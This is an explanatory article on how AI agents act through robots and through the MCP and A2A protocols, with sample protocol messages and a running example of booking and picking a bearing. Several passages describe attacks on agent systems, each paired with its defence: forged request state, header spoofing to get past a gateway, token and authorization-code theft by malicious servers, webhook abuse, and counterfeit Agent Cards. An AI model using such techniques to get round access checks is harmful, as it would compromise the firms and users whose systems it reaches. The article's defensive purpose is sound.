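# How AI agents act through robots and through the MCP and A2A protocols

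## What it takes for a model to act

An AI model turns inputs into outputs. A language model takes in text, and often images, and produces more text; some models built for robots produce numbers. The output changes nothing outside the computer until other software or hardware acts on it. An agent is a model run in a loop. It observes a situation, chooses an action, has it carried out, and uses the result to choose the next one. The loop ends when the model's output marks the task as finished, or when a person or a program stops it.

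A model only outputs a proposed action. Other systems carry it out, either electronically, as when a program looks up a record, or physically, as when a robot arm closes its gripper. How often a proposal has the intended effect depends heavily on those systems.

### From proposal to effect

Function calling, which OpenAI added to its models in June 2023, is a simple electronic case. OpenAI's *Function calling and other API updates* (2023) describes how a developer gives the model descriptions of functions, such as one that returns the weather. When a user asks about the weather in Boston, the model produces structured text that names the function and fills in the place and the unit of temperature. This request is a tool call. The developer's code, not the model, executes the function (Willison, 2023) and passes the result back to the model. If the code discards the request, nothing happens.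 A person can also step in before the function runs, and OpenAI advised developers to ask for the user's confirmation before an agent sends an email, posts online or buys something.

Engineers often call the software around the model a harness. *Code as Agent Harness*, a 2026 survey, extends the term to robotics, describing harnesses that generate code for a robot, run it, monitor the outcome and repeat the process.

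Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, built an early physical version of the loop around a mobile robot with one arm in an office kitchen. Their system, SayCan, combined a language model with a stock of trained skills, each with a short label such as "find a sponge". At every step the language model estimated how likely each label was to be a useful next step for the user's instruction. A separately trained function estimated, from the current camera image, how likely the robot was to succeed at that skill from where it stood. SayCan multiplied the two:

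score = p(skill is useful, given the instruction) × p(skill succeeds, given the current state)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a user has spilled a drink and the language model rates "pick up the sponge" at 0.5 and "find a sponge" at 0.3. No sponge is in view, so picking one up has a 0.1 chance of success and finding one has a 0.9 chance. Multiplying each rating by its chance of success gives 0.05 and 0.27, so the robot looks for a sponge. The system then adds that step to the language model's prompt and scores all the skills again, repeating until "done" scores highest.

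Ahn and colleagues scored plans and executions separately, and their results show that a robot can fail at a task even when the plan is correct. Across 101 instructions in a mock kitchen, SayCan chose a correct sequence of skills 84% of the time and the robot completed the task 74% of the time. In a real kitchen, the figures were 81% and 60%. When the researchers added skills for opening and closing drawers, all 21 plans were correct, but the robot carried out only a third of them. These results date from 2022 and are weak evidence about robots today, but better planning by the language model would not have prevented the drawer failures. Planning also depended on information from the robot. Without estimates of whether each skill would physically succeed, the share of correct plans fell from 84% to 67%.

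Feedback was the weak part of this loop. SayCan got information about its surroundings only through the success estimates at the next decision, so if the robot failed at a skill, the system might have no way to detect the failure.

### A running example

One invented task will show how the different kinds of machinery connect. On Monday, a repair firm tells its agent to get a replacement bearing to a customer's factory by Wednesday. The agent has to find the bearing in the firm's stock database, book transport with a haulage company and have a robot arm in the warehouse pick the bearing up.

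To search the database, the agent makes a tool call with the name of a search function and the part number, and gets back a shelf, a bin and a quantity. The model's application and the database were probably written by different people, so they need a protocol, an agreed set of rules for the messages that programs exchange. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for this purpose. According to Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (2024), developers put their data or tools behind a program called a server, and AI applications connect to it through clients.

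Booking the lorry differs because the haulage company has its own agent, which may need to check routes, propose another time or wait for a dispatcher. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) covers this kind of delegation. *Announcing the Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* (Surapaneni, Jha and colleagues, 2025) describes a client agent that formulates a task and a remote agent that acts on it. Before the remote agent acts, the client reads its published Agent Card, which lists what it can do. The repair firm's agent receives messages about the state of the task and, at the end, a booking, without ever seeing the haulage company's database.

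Picking up the bearing requires a robot and a policy, a function that maps observations to actions. In *Vision-Language-Action Models*, Kadam and Parsa (2026) write a policy as π(Aₜ | oₜ). The observation oₜ contains the camera images, the instruction and the robot's readings of its own position at time t. The output Aₜ is an action chunk, a short sequence of future actions that the policy predicts in one pass.

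The form of an action depends on the system. In the robot model RT-2, an action is a line of text. In *RT-2*, Brohan, Brown and colleagues (2023) trained a model that already handled images and language to output the robot's next action as a string of whole numbers. One number encodes whether to stop, three encode a change in position, three a change in rotation and one the opening of the gripper, with each continuous quantity divided into 256 steps. Their sample string, 1 128 91 241 5 101 127, is one number short of this format. Software turns the numbers back into a displacement, and the robot's controller has to find joint positions that produce it.

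ISO (2021), the international standards body, defines an actuator in its robotics vocabulary as a mechanism that converts electrical, hydraulic, pneumatic or other energy into motion of the robot. An electric motor in an elbow joint is an actuator. The end effector is the device at the tip of the arm that does the job, such as a gripper, welding gun or spray gun.

"Degrees of freedom" has a narrow and a wide meaning. In the narrow sense, a rigid object in space has at most six, three for position and three for orientation, which is why RT-2 uses six numbers for displacement. ISO (2025), in a draft of the vocabulary, uses only the narrow meaning and advises against applying the term to a robot's own motion. Robotics researchers still use the wide meaning, which is the number of independent ways a robot can move, commonly one for each powered joint. Ahn and colleagues, for example, report a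 seven-degree-of-freedom arm.

The control rate is the number of commands a robot receives per second, measured in hertz. The largest version of RT-2 produced one to three actions per second, and a smaller version produced about five. Later systems make up for a slow model by sending actions in chunks of several at a time. According to Kadam and Parsa, one such system, π₀, takes 73 milliseconds to compute a chunk but controls a robot at up to 50 hertz, or one command every 20 milliseconds.

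### How the two routes developed

SayCan, published in April 2022, could choose only among skills that somebody had already trained. To move a can "a bit to the right", a planner of that type needs a skill for that movement. That September, *Code as Policies* (Liang, Huang et al., 2022) had the language model write a small program instead. The program could read the gripper's position, add a tenth to one coordinate and send the gripper there, or keep the robot moving until a detector found an apple. Before the program ran, other software rejected it if it contained import statements, certain special variables or calls that execute further code. These checks protected the computer but did not limit where the arm could go.

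RT-2 removed the intermediate program in July 2023, since the model's own output encoded the movement. Brohan and colleagues called this a vision-language-action model, a name now used for a family of robot models.

For software agents, function calling had arrived a month before RT-2. It defined how a model requests a function call, but developers still had to write a separate connection for each data source. Anthropic released MCP in November 2024 to replace those connections with one standard. A shared standard saves more work as the number of applications and data sources grows. Ten applications and twenty data sources could need 200 custom links, compared with thirty implementations of a shared protocol. Google announced A2A in April 2025 with more than 50 partner companies and presented it as a complement to MCP. That June, the protocol moved to an independent project whose founders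 included Amazon Web Services and Microsoft (Surapaneni, Segal and Vakoc, 2025, *Google Cloud donates A2A to Linux Foundation*).

The routes have since begun to merge. In August 2026 Anthropic opened a research preview of its Model Hardware Standard, which gives laboratory and factory devices a common set of commands, such as "read" to get a temperature and "write" to set a new one. Agents can reach the devices through MCP. An Anthropic manager told Fortune (2026) that the company wanted to keep scientists from being locked in to one vendor. The standard is still at an early stage, and the published results come from Anthropic's own partners.

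Plenty of software has no connection of this kind, but an agent can still operate it through the ordinary screen. *Claude Controls Computers* describes commands with which Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet opened applications, fetched data from files and filled in forms, and warns that the feature was unfinished. The repair firm's agent would have to find the search box in the stock program, click on it, type the part number and read the shelf from a screenshot of the results. Each step takes another turn of the loop and could go wrong, and a redesigned window can disrupt the whole sequence. A tool call gets the same answer in one exchange, with named fields that a program can check. Tool access is also easier to restrict, because the server can offer a search function and leave out the one that deletes records, whereas a logged-in screen offers everything the user is allowed to do. Claw Times,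 summarising an Anthropic blog post, reports that Claude first looks for a direct connection to an application and points and types only when it finds none.

### Digital and physical action compared

Speed matters more when a model controls the arm than when it makes the booking. The stock database stays unchanged while the model computes, and A2A allows for tasks that take hours or even days when people are involved, but a bearing that starts to roll keeps moving while the model computes. *Robot-Use Agents* (Isola, 2026), an essay on letting general language models operate robots, lists the delay between commands among the main remaining limitations and attributes it to both slow reasoning and internet speeds. One way to avoid the delay is to have the model write a script for the steps that must happen quickly. In Anthropic's tests of the hardware standard, Claude adjusted a laser, checked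 the beam through a camera and repeated this until it could write a script that aligned the laser without further reasoning.

Both digital and physical actions vary in how easily they can be undone. Looking up a bearing changes nothing, and the haulage company may let the firm cancel a booking for a fee. But nobody can unsend an email, and OpenAI's advice about confirmation concerned purely digital actions. If the arm puts a bearing in the wrong crate, a worker can take it out, but a bearing dropped on concrete may be scrap.

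Software also gives much clearer evidence of success, because the database returns a record or an error message. Even so, a confirmed booking for Thursday can register as a success in the haulage company's system while failing the customer. For the arm, even checking whether it has done what it was told takes sensors and judgement. ISO's draft has separate terms for the position that a program commands and the position that the robot attains. Ahn and colleagues had three people watch each attempt and counted a success when two of them agreed. *Beyond NL2Code* (2026), a survey of code-writing models, traces the difficulty to a mismatch between code, which is discrete and symbolic, and movement, which is continuous, partly random and sensitive to contact and calibration. An agent can also mistake the type of failure. When Genentech researchers tried the hardware standard on protein samples,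 foam in the samples caused errors, and they had to guide Claude to see that these were physical failures rather than software faults.

An agent can repeat a failed database query with almost no effort. Repeating a booking is riskier, because if the original request went through and only the confirmation was lost, the firm now has two lorries. A failed grasp may knock the bearing to the back of the bin, making the next attempt harder, and in experiments a person often has to put everything back. Physical practice is slow for the same reason. Collecting the robot demonstrations used to train RT-2 took 13 robots 17 months.

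A bad booking costs somebody money and a leaked customer record harms a person who may be on another continent, whereas a robot arm endangers whoever is close to it. ISO's draft defines a robot's maximum space as the space that its moving parts, end effector and workpiece can sweep, so a long part in the gripper widens the danger zone. Once a robot is available as a tool, a mistaken or malicious tool call can also swing an arm at a person standing next to it. Isola warns that the link between a cloud model and a robot could be open to hackers.

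## How a model uses tools through MCP

The repair firm's agent has to find out whether the firm has bearing 6204-2RS in stock, but the model cannot access the stock database directly. MCP connects the two through a host, a client and a server. The host is the AI application, which runs the agent's loop and assembles everything the model reads. The server provides access to the stock database, and the client, which runs inside the host, manages the connection to that server. Each client connects to only one server, so a host that uses five servers runs five clients.

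A server can run on the same machine as the host and exchange text with it through the operating system's standard input and output (stdio). A remote server receives messages over HTTP, as a website does. According to Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026), every message follows JSON-RPC 2.0, an older convention for asking another program to run a named procedure. A request contains a method name, parameters and an ID, and the response repeats the ID so that the client can match the two. Besides tools, which let a model act, servers can offer documents and prompt templates through MCP.

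### One call from start to finish

The client first asks the stock server which tools it offers. In the current version of MCP, named 2026-07-28 after its release date, the request looks like this:

```json
{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 1, "method": "tools/list", "params": {"_meta": { ... }}}
```

The `_meta` field holds the protocol version and the optional features that the client supports. The server replies with a description of each tool:

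```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 1,
  "result": {
    "resultType": "complete",
    "tools": [{
      "name": "search_stock",
      "description": "Find where a part is stored and how many are available",
      "inputSchema": {
        "type": "object",
        "properties": {
          "part_number": {"type": "string", "description": "Manufacturer's part number"}
        },
        "required": ["part_number"]
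      }
    }],
    "ttlMs": 300000,
    "cacheScope": "private"
  }
}
```

The input schema uses JSON Schema, a language for describing the permitted shape of data. This schema requires an object with a text field called `part_number`. The last two fields mean that the client may reuse the list for 300,000 milliseconds (five minutes) and that shared caches must not pass it to other users.

The host now puts the tool's name, description and schema into the model's context, which is the text the model reads before producing its next output. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) says only that tool names should be unique within a server, so if two connected servers each offer a tool called "search", the host has to tell them apart, for instance by adding a prefix. The list of tools can also depend on the user's permissions. For an employee who may view stock but not reserve it, the model's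 context need not include a reservation tool.

The model reads the user's request alongside the tool description and outputs a call to `search_stock` with the part number. The host works out which client serves that tool and may ask the user to approve the call. The client then sends it:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 2,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "search_stock",
    "arguments": {"part_number": "6204-2RS"},
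    "_meta": { ... }
  }
}
```

The server checks the arguments, queries the database and responds:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 2,
  "result": {
    "resultType": "complete",
    "content": [{"type": "text", "text": "{\"shelf\": \"C4\", \"bin\": 12, \"quantity\": 3}"}],
    "structuredContent": {"shelf": "C4", "bin": 12, "quantity": 3},
    "isError": false
  }
}
```

The same answer appears twice because older clients read only the text, while newer ones can read the named fields directly. A server can also publish a schema for its results, which lets the client detect a missing quantity before the result reaches the model. The host adds the result to the context and runs the model again. Three bearings are in bin 12 on shelf C4, and the agent can now book the lorry.

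An MCP server reports failed tool calls in two ways. If the call names a tool that does not exist, the server returns a protocol error with a numeric code, which is seldom much use to a model. If an argument is invalid, such as a part number without its suffix, the server returns an ordinary result with `isError` set to true and a message explaining the problem. The specification advises clients to pass these messages to the model, which can often correct the argument and call the tool again.

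### What a shared protocol saves

Connecting M applications to N tools takes up to M × N custom adapters. A shared standard reduces this to about M + N implementations, which is up to (M − 1)(N − 1) − 1 fewer. A single application gains nothing, and two applications with two tools need four either way, but the difference grows quickly as more applications and tools are added. Anthropic's directory for Claude lists over 950 MCP servers. If four applications each wanted all 950, they would need 3,800 custom adapters, or 954 implementations of the protocol.

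In *The next generation of MCP* (Carey, 2026), Tom Moor, head of engineering at Linear, a company that makes work-tracking software, says Linear built one MCP server that works with whichever AI client its users bring, instead of building hundreds of integrations.

The formula counts adapters but not the work of maintaining them. Developers still have to write the code behind each server, and they have to update both clients and servers when the standard changes. Optional features also weaken the promise that any client works with any server, because a client can't use a tool that depends on a feature it doesn't support.

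### The 2026 revision

Until July 2026, a client had to open a session before it could call a tool on a remote server. Under the previous version, dated 2025-11-25, the stock query began with a handshake:

```
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
Host: stock.example
Content-Type: application/json

{"id": 1, "jsonrpc": "2.0", "method": "initialize",
 "params": {"clientInfo": {"name": "repair-desk", "version": "1.0"},
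            "protocolVersion": "2025-11-25", "capabilities": {}}}
```

The server's response carried a session ID, which the client repeated on every later request:

```
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
Host: stock.example
Content-Type: application/json
Mcp-Session-Id: 7f3a-91c2

{"id": 2, "jsonrpc": "2.0", "method": "tools/call",
 "params": {"name": "search_stock", "arguments": {"part_number": "6204-2RS"}}}
```

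This worked well for one client and one server on the same machine. But a busy remote service runs many copies of a server behind a load balancer, a program that spreads requests among them. According to Google, each session was stored in the memory of one copy, so every later request from that client had to go to that copy. Operators who wanted to add, remove or update copies had to preserve the open sessions or break them.

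The new version drops the handshake and the session. Each request now carries everything a server needs to process it:

```
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
Host: stock.example
Content-Type: application/json
Mcp-Name: search_stock
Mcp-Method: tools/call
MCP-Protocol-Version: 2026-07-28

{"id": 1, "jsonrpc": "2.0", "method": "tools/call",
 "params": {
   "name": "search_stock",
   "arguments": {"part_number": "6204-2RS"},
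   "_meta": {
     "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientInfo": {"name": "repair-desk", "version": "1.0"},
     "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion": "2026-07-28",
     "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities": {}
   }}}
```

Any copy of the server can answer a request. A client can send a `server/discover` request to learn in advance what a server supports, but it does not have to.

The `Mcp-Method` and `Mcp-Name` headers repeat information from the request body so that a gateway, a program that filters traffic before it reaches the server, can route or limit calls without reading the JSON. A firm could allow a thousand stock searches an hour but only ten reservations. The server must reject a request whose headers don't match its body, because otherwise a caller could name a harmless tool in the header to get past the gateway and a different one in the body.

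Some examples in the announcements do not match the final specification, so developers who copy them may run into trouble. The sample call in the project's release post (Model Context Protocol, 2026) omits the protocol version and the capabilities from `_meta`, and a server must refuse a request that lacks either. The project's May post on the release candidate spells one result type `inputRequired`, which later became `input_required`. The project also renumbered several error codes before the final release. *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (Granados, 2026) still described this version of the specification as the latest in early September.

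#### Handles in place of sessions

Some work needs memory between calls. If the agent wants to reserve the bearing and a tube of grease for the same job, the server has to link the two items. The tool that opens the reservation can now return a handle, an identifier such as `res_8841`, which the model passes as an ordinary argument when it adds each item.

The MCP project says that a handle works better than a hidden session because the model can see the handle and use it across tools, but the project's release posts give no measurements. The design depends on the model copying the right identifier. In *MCP Is Growing Up* (Jones, 2026), a vice-president of the Agentic AI Foundation, which oversees MCP, warns about handles that work like a master key for whoever holds them. The specification says that a server with logins should check the caller's permission on every call, even when the handle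 is valid. It also suggests stating in the tool's description how long a handle lasts, so that the model has this information when it opens a reservation.

#### When the server needs an answer

A reservation may need a job number that the model does not have. Older servers sent the question to the client over a connection that both sides kept open. A server now ends the call with a request for input:

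```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 3,
  "result": {
    "resultType": "input_required",
    "inputRequests": {
      "job": {
        "method": "elicitation/create",
        "params": {
          "mode": "form",
          "message": "Which job is this bearing for?",
          "requestedSchema": {
            "type": "object",
            "properties": {"job_number": {"type": "string"}},
            "required": ["job_number"]
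          }
        }
      }
    },
    "requestState": "..."
  }
}
```

The client shows the form to the user, then repeats the original call with a new ID, the user's answer and the unchanged `requestState`. This field contains whatever the server needs to resume the work, so a different instance of the server can finish it.

Because `requestState` passes through the client, someone could alter it. The sample value in the May post, from a request to delete three files, is only encoded, so anyone can decode it to a step number and the file names a, b and c, then substitute another name. Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (2026) therefore tells servers to treat the field as if an attacker controlled it. If the contents affect permissions or access to data, the server must protect them cryptographically and reject anything that fails the check. It should also tie the state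 to one user and one request and make it expire soon. Even then, a client could submit the same valid state twice, so a server that must act only once has to enforce that itself.

#### Long-running work

Counting every part in the warehouse database might take ten minutes, too long to hold a connection open. The Tasks extension, an optional addition to MCP, lets a server answer a tool call with a task ID instead of a result. The client then asks for the status at intervals the server suggests. Vaswani (2026) demonstrates this with a simulated report in *Handle long-running MCP tool calls with the MCP Tasks extension*. His server immediately returns an ID with the status "working" and suggests checking every second. After about half a minute, the status request returns "completed" and the finished text.

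A task can also be waiting for input, failed or cancelled. According to Model Context Protocol's *Tasks*, a task counts as "completed" even if the tool ran and returned an error message, while "failed" is only for errors in the protocol itself. An agent that reads the status but not the result could therefore report a failed stock count as done. The server must acknowledge a request to cancel a task but does not have to stop the work.

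If the client has declared that it can handle tasks, the server alone decides whether a call becomes one. An experimental version from 2025 let a client list its tasks. The new version removes that function because, without sessions, a server had no natural way to tell whose tasks to list.

The revision also removes the ability to resume a broken response. If the connection drops during a call, the client has to send the call again, and a tool that has already reserved the bearing may reserve a second one.

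### Authorization

The stock server must check who a request is made for and what that person allows. For remote servers, MCP relies on OAuth, the standard that lets one website use a person's account on another. An authorization server, often the firm's existing login system, issues an access token, a string of characters that the client attaches to every request and the MCP server checks. The token can carry named permissions called scopes. The stock server might define `stock:read` for searches and `stock:reserve` for reservations.

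Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) sets out the authorization sequence. The client sends a request without a token, and the server refuses it, naming the required scope and pointing to its authorization server. The client opens a browser window where the user logs in and agrees to grant access. The authorization server sends the browser back to the client with a short-lived code, which the client exchanges for a token. If the agent later tries to reserve a bearing with a token that covers only `stock:read`, the server refuses again and names the missing scope. The client can then ask the user for both permissions together.

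Each token is valid for one MCP server. A server must reject tokens meant for another server and must not pass on the tokens it receives. Without these rules, a dishonest supplier that runs a stock server could collect its callers' tokens and use them to get into the firm's accounts.

One of the July changes guards against an attack that matters more when a client talks to many servers. Suppose the agent connects to a malicious server that has its own authorization server. When the login starts, the attacker redirects the browser to the legitimate login page of the stock system. The user recognises the page and agrees, and the legitimate system issues a code. The client still has the attacker's server on record as the issuer, so it sends the code there, and the attacker can redeem it. Under the new rules, the client records the expected issuer before the login begins and must discard any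 response that contains a different one. The protection is incomplete because authorization servers are only advised to include their identity in the response. If a legitimate server leaves it out and has not advertised support for including it, the client proceeds as before. According to the specification, a future version is expected to make including it compulsory.

The revision also binds a client's own credentials to the authorization server that issued them, so the client cannot use them with another server. Clients must now declare their application type when they register. This fixes a common problem in which some login systems mistook desktop applications for websites and refused to send the user back to a program on the same machine.

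The preferred way for a client to register is now to publish a description of itself at a web address and use that address as its ID. Carey expects the older method, in which a client signs up with each authorization server it uses, to disappear after the summer of 2027.

Authorization remains optional in MCP, and the OAuth rules do not apply to a server that runs over stdio on the user's own machine. Such a server takes its credentials from its environment, such as a password stored in the system's settings. For companies, Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) describes an extension that lets an administrator approve a server once for the whole organisation. Employees then get access through their existing groups when they first log in. They don't have to go through a consent screen, but the administrator has to judge the risk for all of them.

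A scope covers a type of action, and `stock:reserve` permits a sensible reservation and a foolish one alike.

### What tools cost the model

Every tool description takes up space in the model's context. The name, description and input schema of `search_stock` come to about 240 characters, or some 60 tokens (the units in which models read text) at the usual estimate of four characters per token. Real tools often take more, because they have a dozen parameters and a paragraph of instructions. If a firm connects 20 servers with 15 tools each, and the average description takes 600 tokens, the descriptions fill 180,000 tokens of context before the user has asked for anything. The loop includes them again at every step. Providers can cache text that stays the same, which is why the new specification says servers should list their tools in a fixed order. Caching reduces the computation needed to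 process the descriptions, but they still take up the same space in the context.

A long list also makes it harder for the model to choose the right tool. If the firm's servers offer `search_stock`, `find_part` and `lookup_inventory`, the model has to infer from short descriptions which one covers the right warehouse. A wrong choice may return a plausible answer from the wrong database, and the protocol won't mark it as an error.

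One response is tool search, in which the host keeps the tool descriptions outside the context and gives the model a single tool for searching them. When the model searches for "warehouse stock", the host loads the few descriptions that match. In the example of 300 tools, loading five would take 3,000 tokens, plus the tokens for the search tool's own description. However, searching adds a step to the loop, and if the search misses the right tool, the model cannot call it.

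With code execution, the model writes a short program that calls the tools as functions, and the host runs it in a sealed environment. Suppose the firm wants to know which of its 400 common parts are running low. With ordinary calls, 400 results pass through the context, which takes 20,000 tokens if each result is 50 tokens long. A program can make the same calls, compare each quantity with its minimum and print only the numbers of the six parts that need ordering. The approach resembles the robot programs in *Code as Policies* and has a similar weakness, since one approved program can contain hundreds of actions that nobody checks individually.

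Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, uses the technique in its Code Mode server. Carey, who writes for the company, reports that the server covers the entire Cloudflare API (the commands for controlling its services) and has handled billions of tool calls since February 2026. That is good evidence that the method can handle heavy traffic, but the count does not measure how often the model's programs were right.

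Schemas help with the narrower problem of invalid inputs. They can require a part number to be text and a quantity to be a whole number between 1 and 50. The July version permits richer rules, such as requiring a delivery address only when the customer wants delivery. Jones welcomes this because developers can move such conditions out of the description and into a form that software can check, but she warns that complicated schemas can slow a system down or open security holes. A correctly written call for bearing 6204-2RS will also pass any schema's checks even if the bearing doesn't fit the customer's machine.

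### Governance and adoption

Anthropic has since donated MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, a project of the Linux Foundation, which hosts many widely used open-source programs. David Soria Parra, an Anthropic employee who co-created the protocol, is still its lead maintainer.

Changes to MCP go through written proposals. A proposal for the core standard now needs a matching test in a public test suite before it can become final, so that independent developers can check whether their software follows the standard. New features can first appear as extensions with their own maintainers and version numbers. Tasks became an extension after a trial in the core standard, and another extension lets servers show interactive pages inside the AI application.

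The July release broke existing software, and the project has promised that this will be rare. A feature marked for removal must now keep working for at least twelve months. Several already are marked, including "sampling", which let a server request text from the client's model. Developers are supposed to call a model provider directly instead. Jones thinks the protocol is better because it does less, but she concedes that this could make it harder to switch between providers.

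On 28 July 2026, the MCP project reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits, the libraries developers use to build clients and servers. Anthropic put the figure at over 400 million the same day, four times the level at the start of the year. Automated systems download the same library each time they rebuild a program, so these totals don't measure the number of developers or users. Anthropic also reports that millions of people use the servers in Claude's directory every day. Honeycomb's figure gives a better sense of the traffic. Agents now make nearly 20% of all monthly interactive queries at the company, whose software helps engineers investigate faults in their systems.

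## How agents delegate work through A2A

Once the bearing is located, the repair firm's agent has to book a lorry. Unlike the stock database, the haulage company's agent plans the work itself and may ask questions or take hours to finish. *Lesson 14*, a tutorial on agent protocols, distinguishes calling a function with given parameters from handing someone else a goal and letting them work out how to reach it.

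A2A treats the remote agent as opaque, so the client cannot see its tools, memory or plan. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) states that the client gets only a card, a task ID and the states the task passes through. The haulage company can therefore keep its prices and customer list private and replace its model without breaking anyone's software. But the repair firm can't check how the remote agent reached a result.

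### Booking the lorry

The client first fetches the haulage company's Agent Card from a fixed path on its website, `/.well-known/agent-card.json`. It has to know the company's web address already, or find it in a catalogue, because A2A has no standard registry of agents. A short card might look like this:

```json
{
  "name": "Haulage booking agent",
  "description": "Books road freight and answers questions about collection times",
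  "version": "2.1.0",
  "supportedInterfaces": [
    {"url": "https://haulage.example/a2a", "protocolBinding": "HTTP+JSON", "protocolVersion": "1.0"}
  ],
  "capabilities": {"streaming": true, "pushNotifications": true},
  "securitySchemes": {
    "account": {"httpAuthSecurityScheme": {"scheme": "Bearer"}}
  },
  "defaultInputModes": ["text/plain"],
  "defaultOutputModes": ["application/json"],
  "skills": [{
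    "id": "book-freight",
    "name": "Book a lorry",
    "description": "Arranges collection and delivery of goods",
    "tags": ["freight", "booking"]
  }]
}
```

The card describes skills in ordinary language, so the client needs a model or a hand-written rule to decide whether "Book a lorry" covers a single boxed bearing. A company can also give clients that have logged in a fuller card, with extra skills or usage limits.

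This card asks for a bearer token, which the client uses like an access token in MCP. A2A leaves it to the two companies to arrange the token. The haulage company might issue one when the repair firm opens an account. The client can then send its message:

```
POST /a2a/message:send HTTP/1.1
Host: haulage.example
Content-Type: application/a2a+json
A2A-Version: 1.0
Authorization: Bearer ...

{
  "message": {
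    "messageId": "msg-1",
    "role": "ROLE_USER",
    "parts": [{"text": "Collect one boxed bearing from our warehouse and deliver it to the customer's factory by noon on Wednesday."}]
  },
  "configuration": {"returnImmediately": true}
}
```

The remote agent can answer a simple question directly. For a booking, it creates a task and returns the task's ID and a context ID that groups related tasks and messages.

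The last line of the request affects how long the client waits. One passage in the A2A Project's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* requires the send operation to return at once, but another makes it wait by default until the task ends or needs something from the client. Ghumare describes waiting as the default and suspects that it causes many timeouts, so developers should set `returnImmediately` to true for slow work.

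A task can be in one of nine states, whose full names all begin with `TASK_STATE_`:

| State | Meaning | In the booking |
|---|---|---|
| `SUBMITTED` | The remote agent has acknowledged the task | The request is in the queue |
| `WORKING` | Work is under way | A dispatcher is choosing a lorry |
| `INPUT_REQUIRED` | The agent needs more information | Does the factory have a loading ramp? |
| `AUTH_REQUIRED` | The agent needs a credential or approval | Express collection costs extra |
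| `COMPLETED` | The task finished successfully | The lorry is booked |
| `FAILED` | The task ended with an error | The booking system crashed |
| `CANCELED` | The task stopped before completion | The customer no longer needs the part |
| `REJECTED` | The agent declined the task | The company doesn't serve that region |
| `UNSPECIFIED` | The state is unknown | |

When the task needs input, the client may find the answer in the repair firm's records or have to ask an employee. It then sends the answer in another message with the same task ID.

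In the `AUTH_REQUIRED` state, by contrast, the approval usually reaches the remote agent by a separate route, such as a login page. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) gives the example of an agent that stops before restarting a payment service in production. If the client is working for another agent, it can put its own task into the same state and pass the request up the chain. The specification recommends sending credentials straight to the agent that needs them, because otherwise every agent along the chain could read them. A later section covers who is responsible for a decision made several agents away.

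After the dispatcher confirms the lorry, the client fetches the finished task:

```json
{
  "id": "task-318",
  "contextId": "ctx-42",
  "status": {"state": "TASK_STATE_COMPLETED"},
  "artifacts": [{
    "artifactId": "booking-1",
    "name": "Transport booking",
    "parts": [{
      "data": {"reference": "HB-5521", "delivery": "Wednesday 09:30"},
      "mediaType": "application/json"
    }]
  }]
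}
```

An artifact is the output of a task, in this case the booking. Remote agents should put results in artifacts, not messages, because the agents don't have to store every message and a client that loses its connection may miss some. `COMPLETED` means only that the remote agent reports the task as finished, so the repair firm's agent still has to compare the delivery time with the deadline.

A completed, failed, cancelled or rejected task accepts no more messages. To try again, the client starts a new task, which can share the old context ID and refer to the earlier task. If the lorry breaks down on Wednesday morning, the booking task stays completed, and the companies need another way to share the news.

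A2A only partly solves the problem of duplicate bookings. If the connection drops before the client gets a task ID, the client can resend the message with the same `messageId`, but the specification only lets remote agents check for duplicates and doesn't require them to. Requesting a list of its tasks first, to see whether the booking exists, is safer for the client.

### Following a task that takes hours

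The simplest way to follow a task is to keep requesting its state, as in MCP's Tasks extension. This polling works even behind a firewall that blocks incoming connections, but it wastes requests. If the dispatcher takes three hours, a client that polls every 30 seconds makes 360 requests, and nearly all of them return the same state.

With streaming, the two sides keep a connection open and the remote agent sends each update as it happens. The first contains the whole task, and later ones contain status changes or pieces of an artifact. Several programs can follow one task, so staff at the repair firm could watch the booking on a dashboard while their agent waits for the result.

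To receive push notifications, the client registers a web address, called a webhook, and disconnects. The remote agent then sends updates to that address. In the specification's example, a client requests a sales report at 11:00 and gets the notification at 18:30. The remote agent must try to deliver each update at least once but may give up after repeated failures, so the client should still poll occasionally. The same update may also arrive twice, and the client must not pay for the lorry again when it receives a duplicate.

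A malicious client could also exploit webhooks by registering an address inside the haulage company's private network, so that the company's own server sends requests there. The specification therefore advises remote agents to refuse private addresses.

### Bindings and version 1.0

A binding defines how A2A's operations are sent over a network. The three standard bindings are JSON-RPC, which MCP also uses; HTTP+JSON, which uses ordinary web requests; and gRPC, which exchanges compact binary messages. To send a message, a client calls `SendMessage` in JSON-RPC or gRPC, or uses `POST /message:send` in HTTP+JSON. An agent that offers several bindings must provide the same functions through each. The client uses the first binding listed in the agent's card that it supports.

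That list is new in version 1.0, which the project froze on 12 March 2026. Cards in version 0.3 had a single main address. Version 1.0 also added the list of tasks, renamed states such as `working` to `TASK_STATE_WORKING`, and removed a label called `kind` from messages. Text that used to be written as `{"kind": "text", "text": "..."}` is now `{"text": "..."}`. These changes break programs written for the old format.

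An agent can support both 0.3 and 1.0 by listing each version in its card. A request without a version header counts as 0.3, so a client that omits the header may get an error from an agent that supports only 1.0. Ghumare's second instalment of *A2A v1.0* (2026) reports that the JavaScript SDK reached 1.0 on 22 July, four months after the specification. Some products document only the older format. Vectara's *A2A Protocol*, for example, describes version 0.3 endpoints.

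### What a signed Agent Card proves

Anyone can copy the haulage company's card, change the address and publish the result. A client that trusts the copy sends its bookings to the attacker. Version 1.0 sets out exact steps for signing cards to prevent this. The company first puts the card into a standard form, with its fields in a fixed order and no unnecessary spaces, so that the same content always produces the same text. It then signs the text with a private key. The client puts the card it received into the same form and checks the signature with the matching public key. If anyone has changed the address, the check fails.

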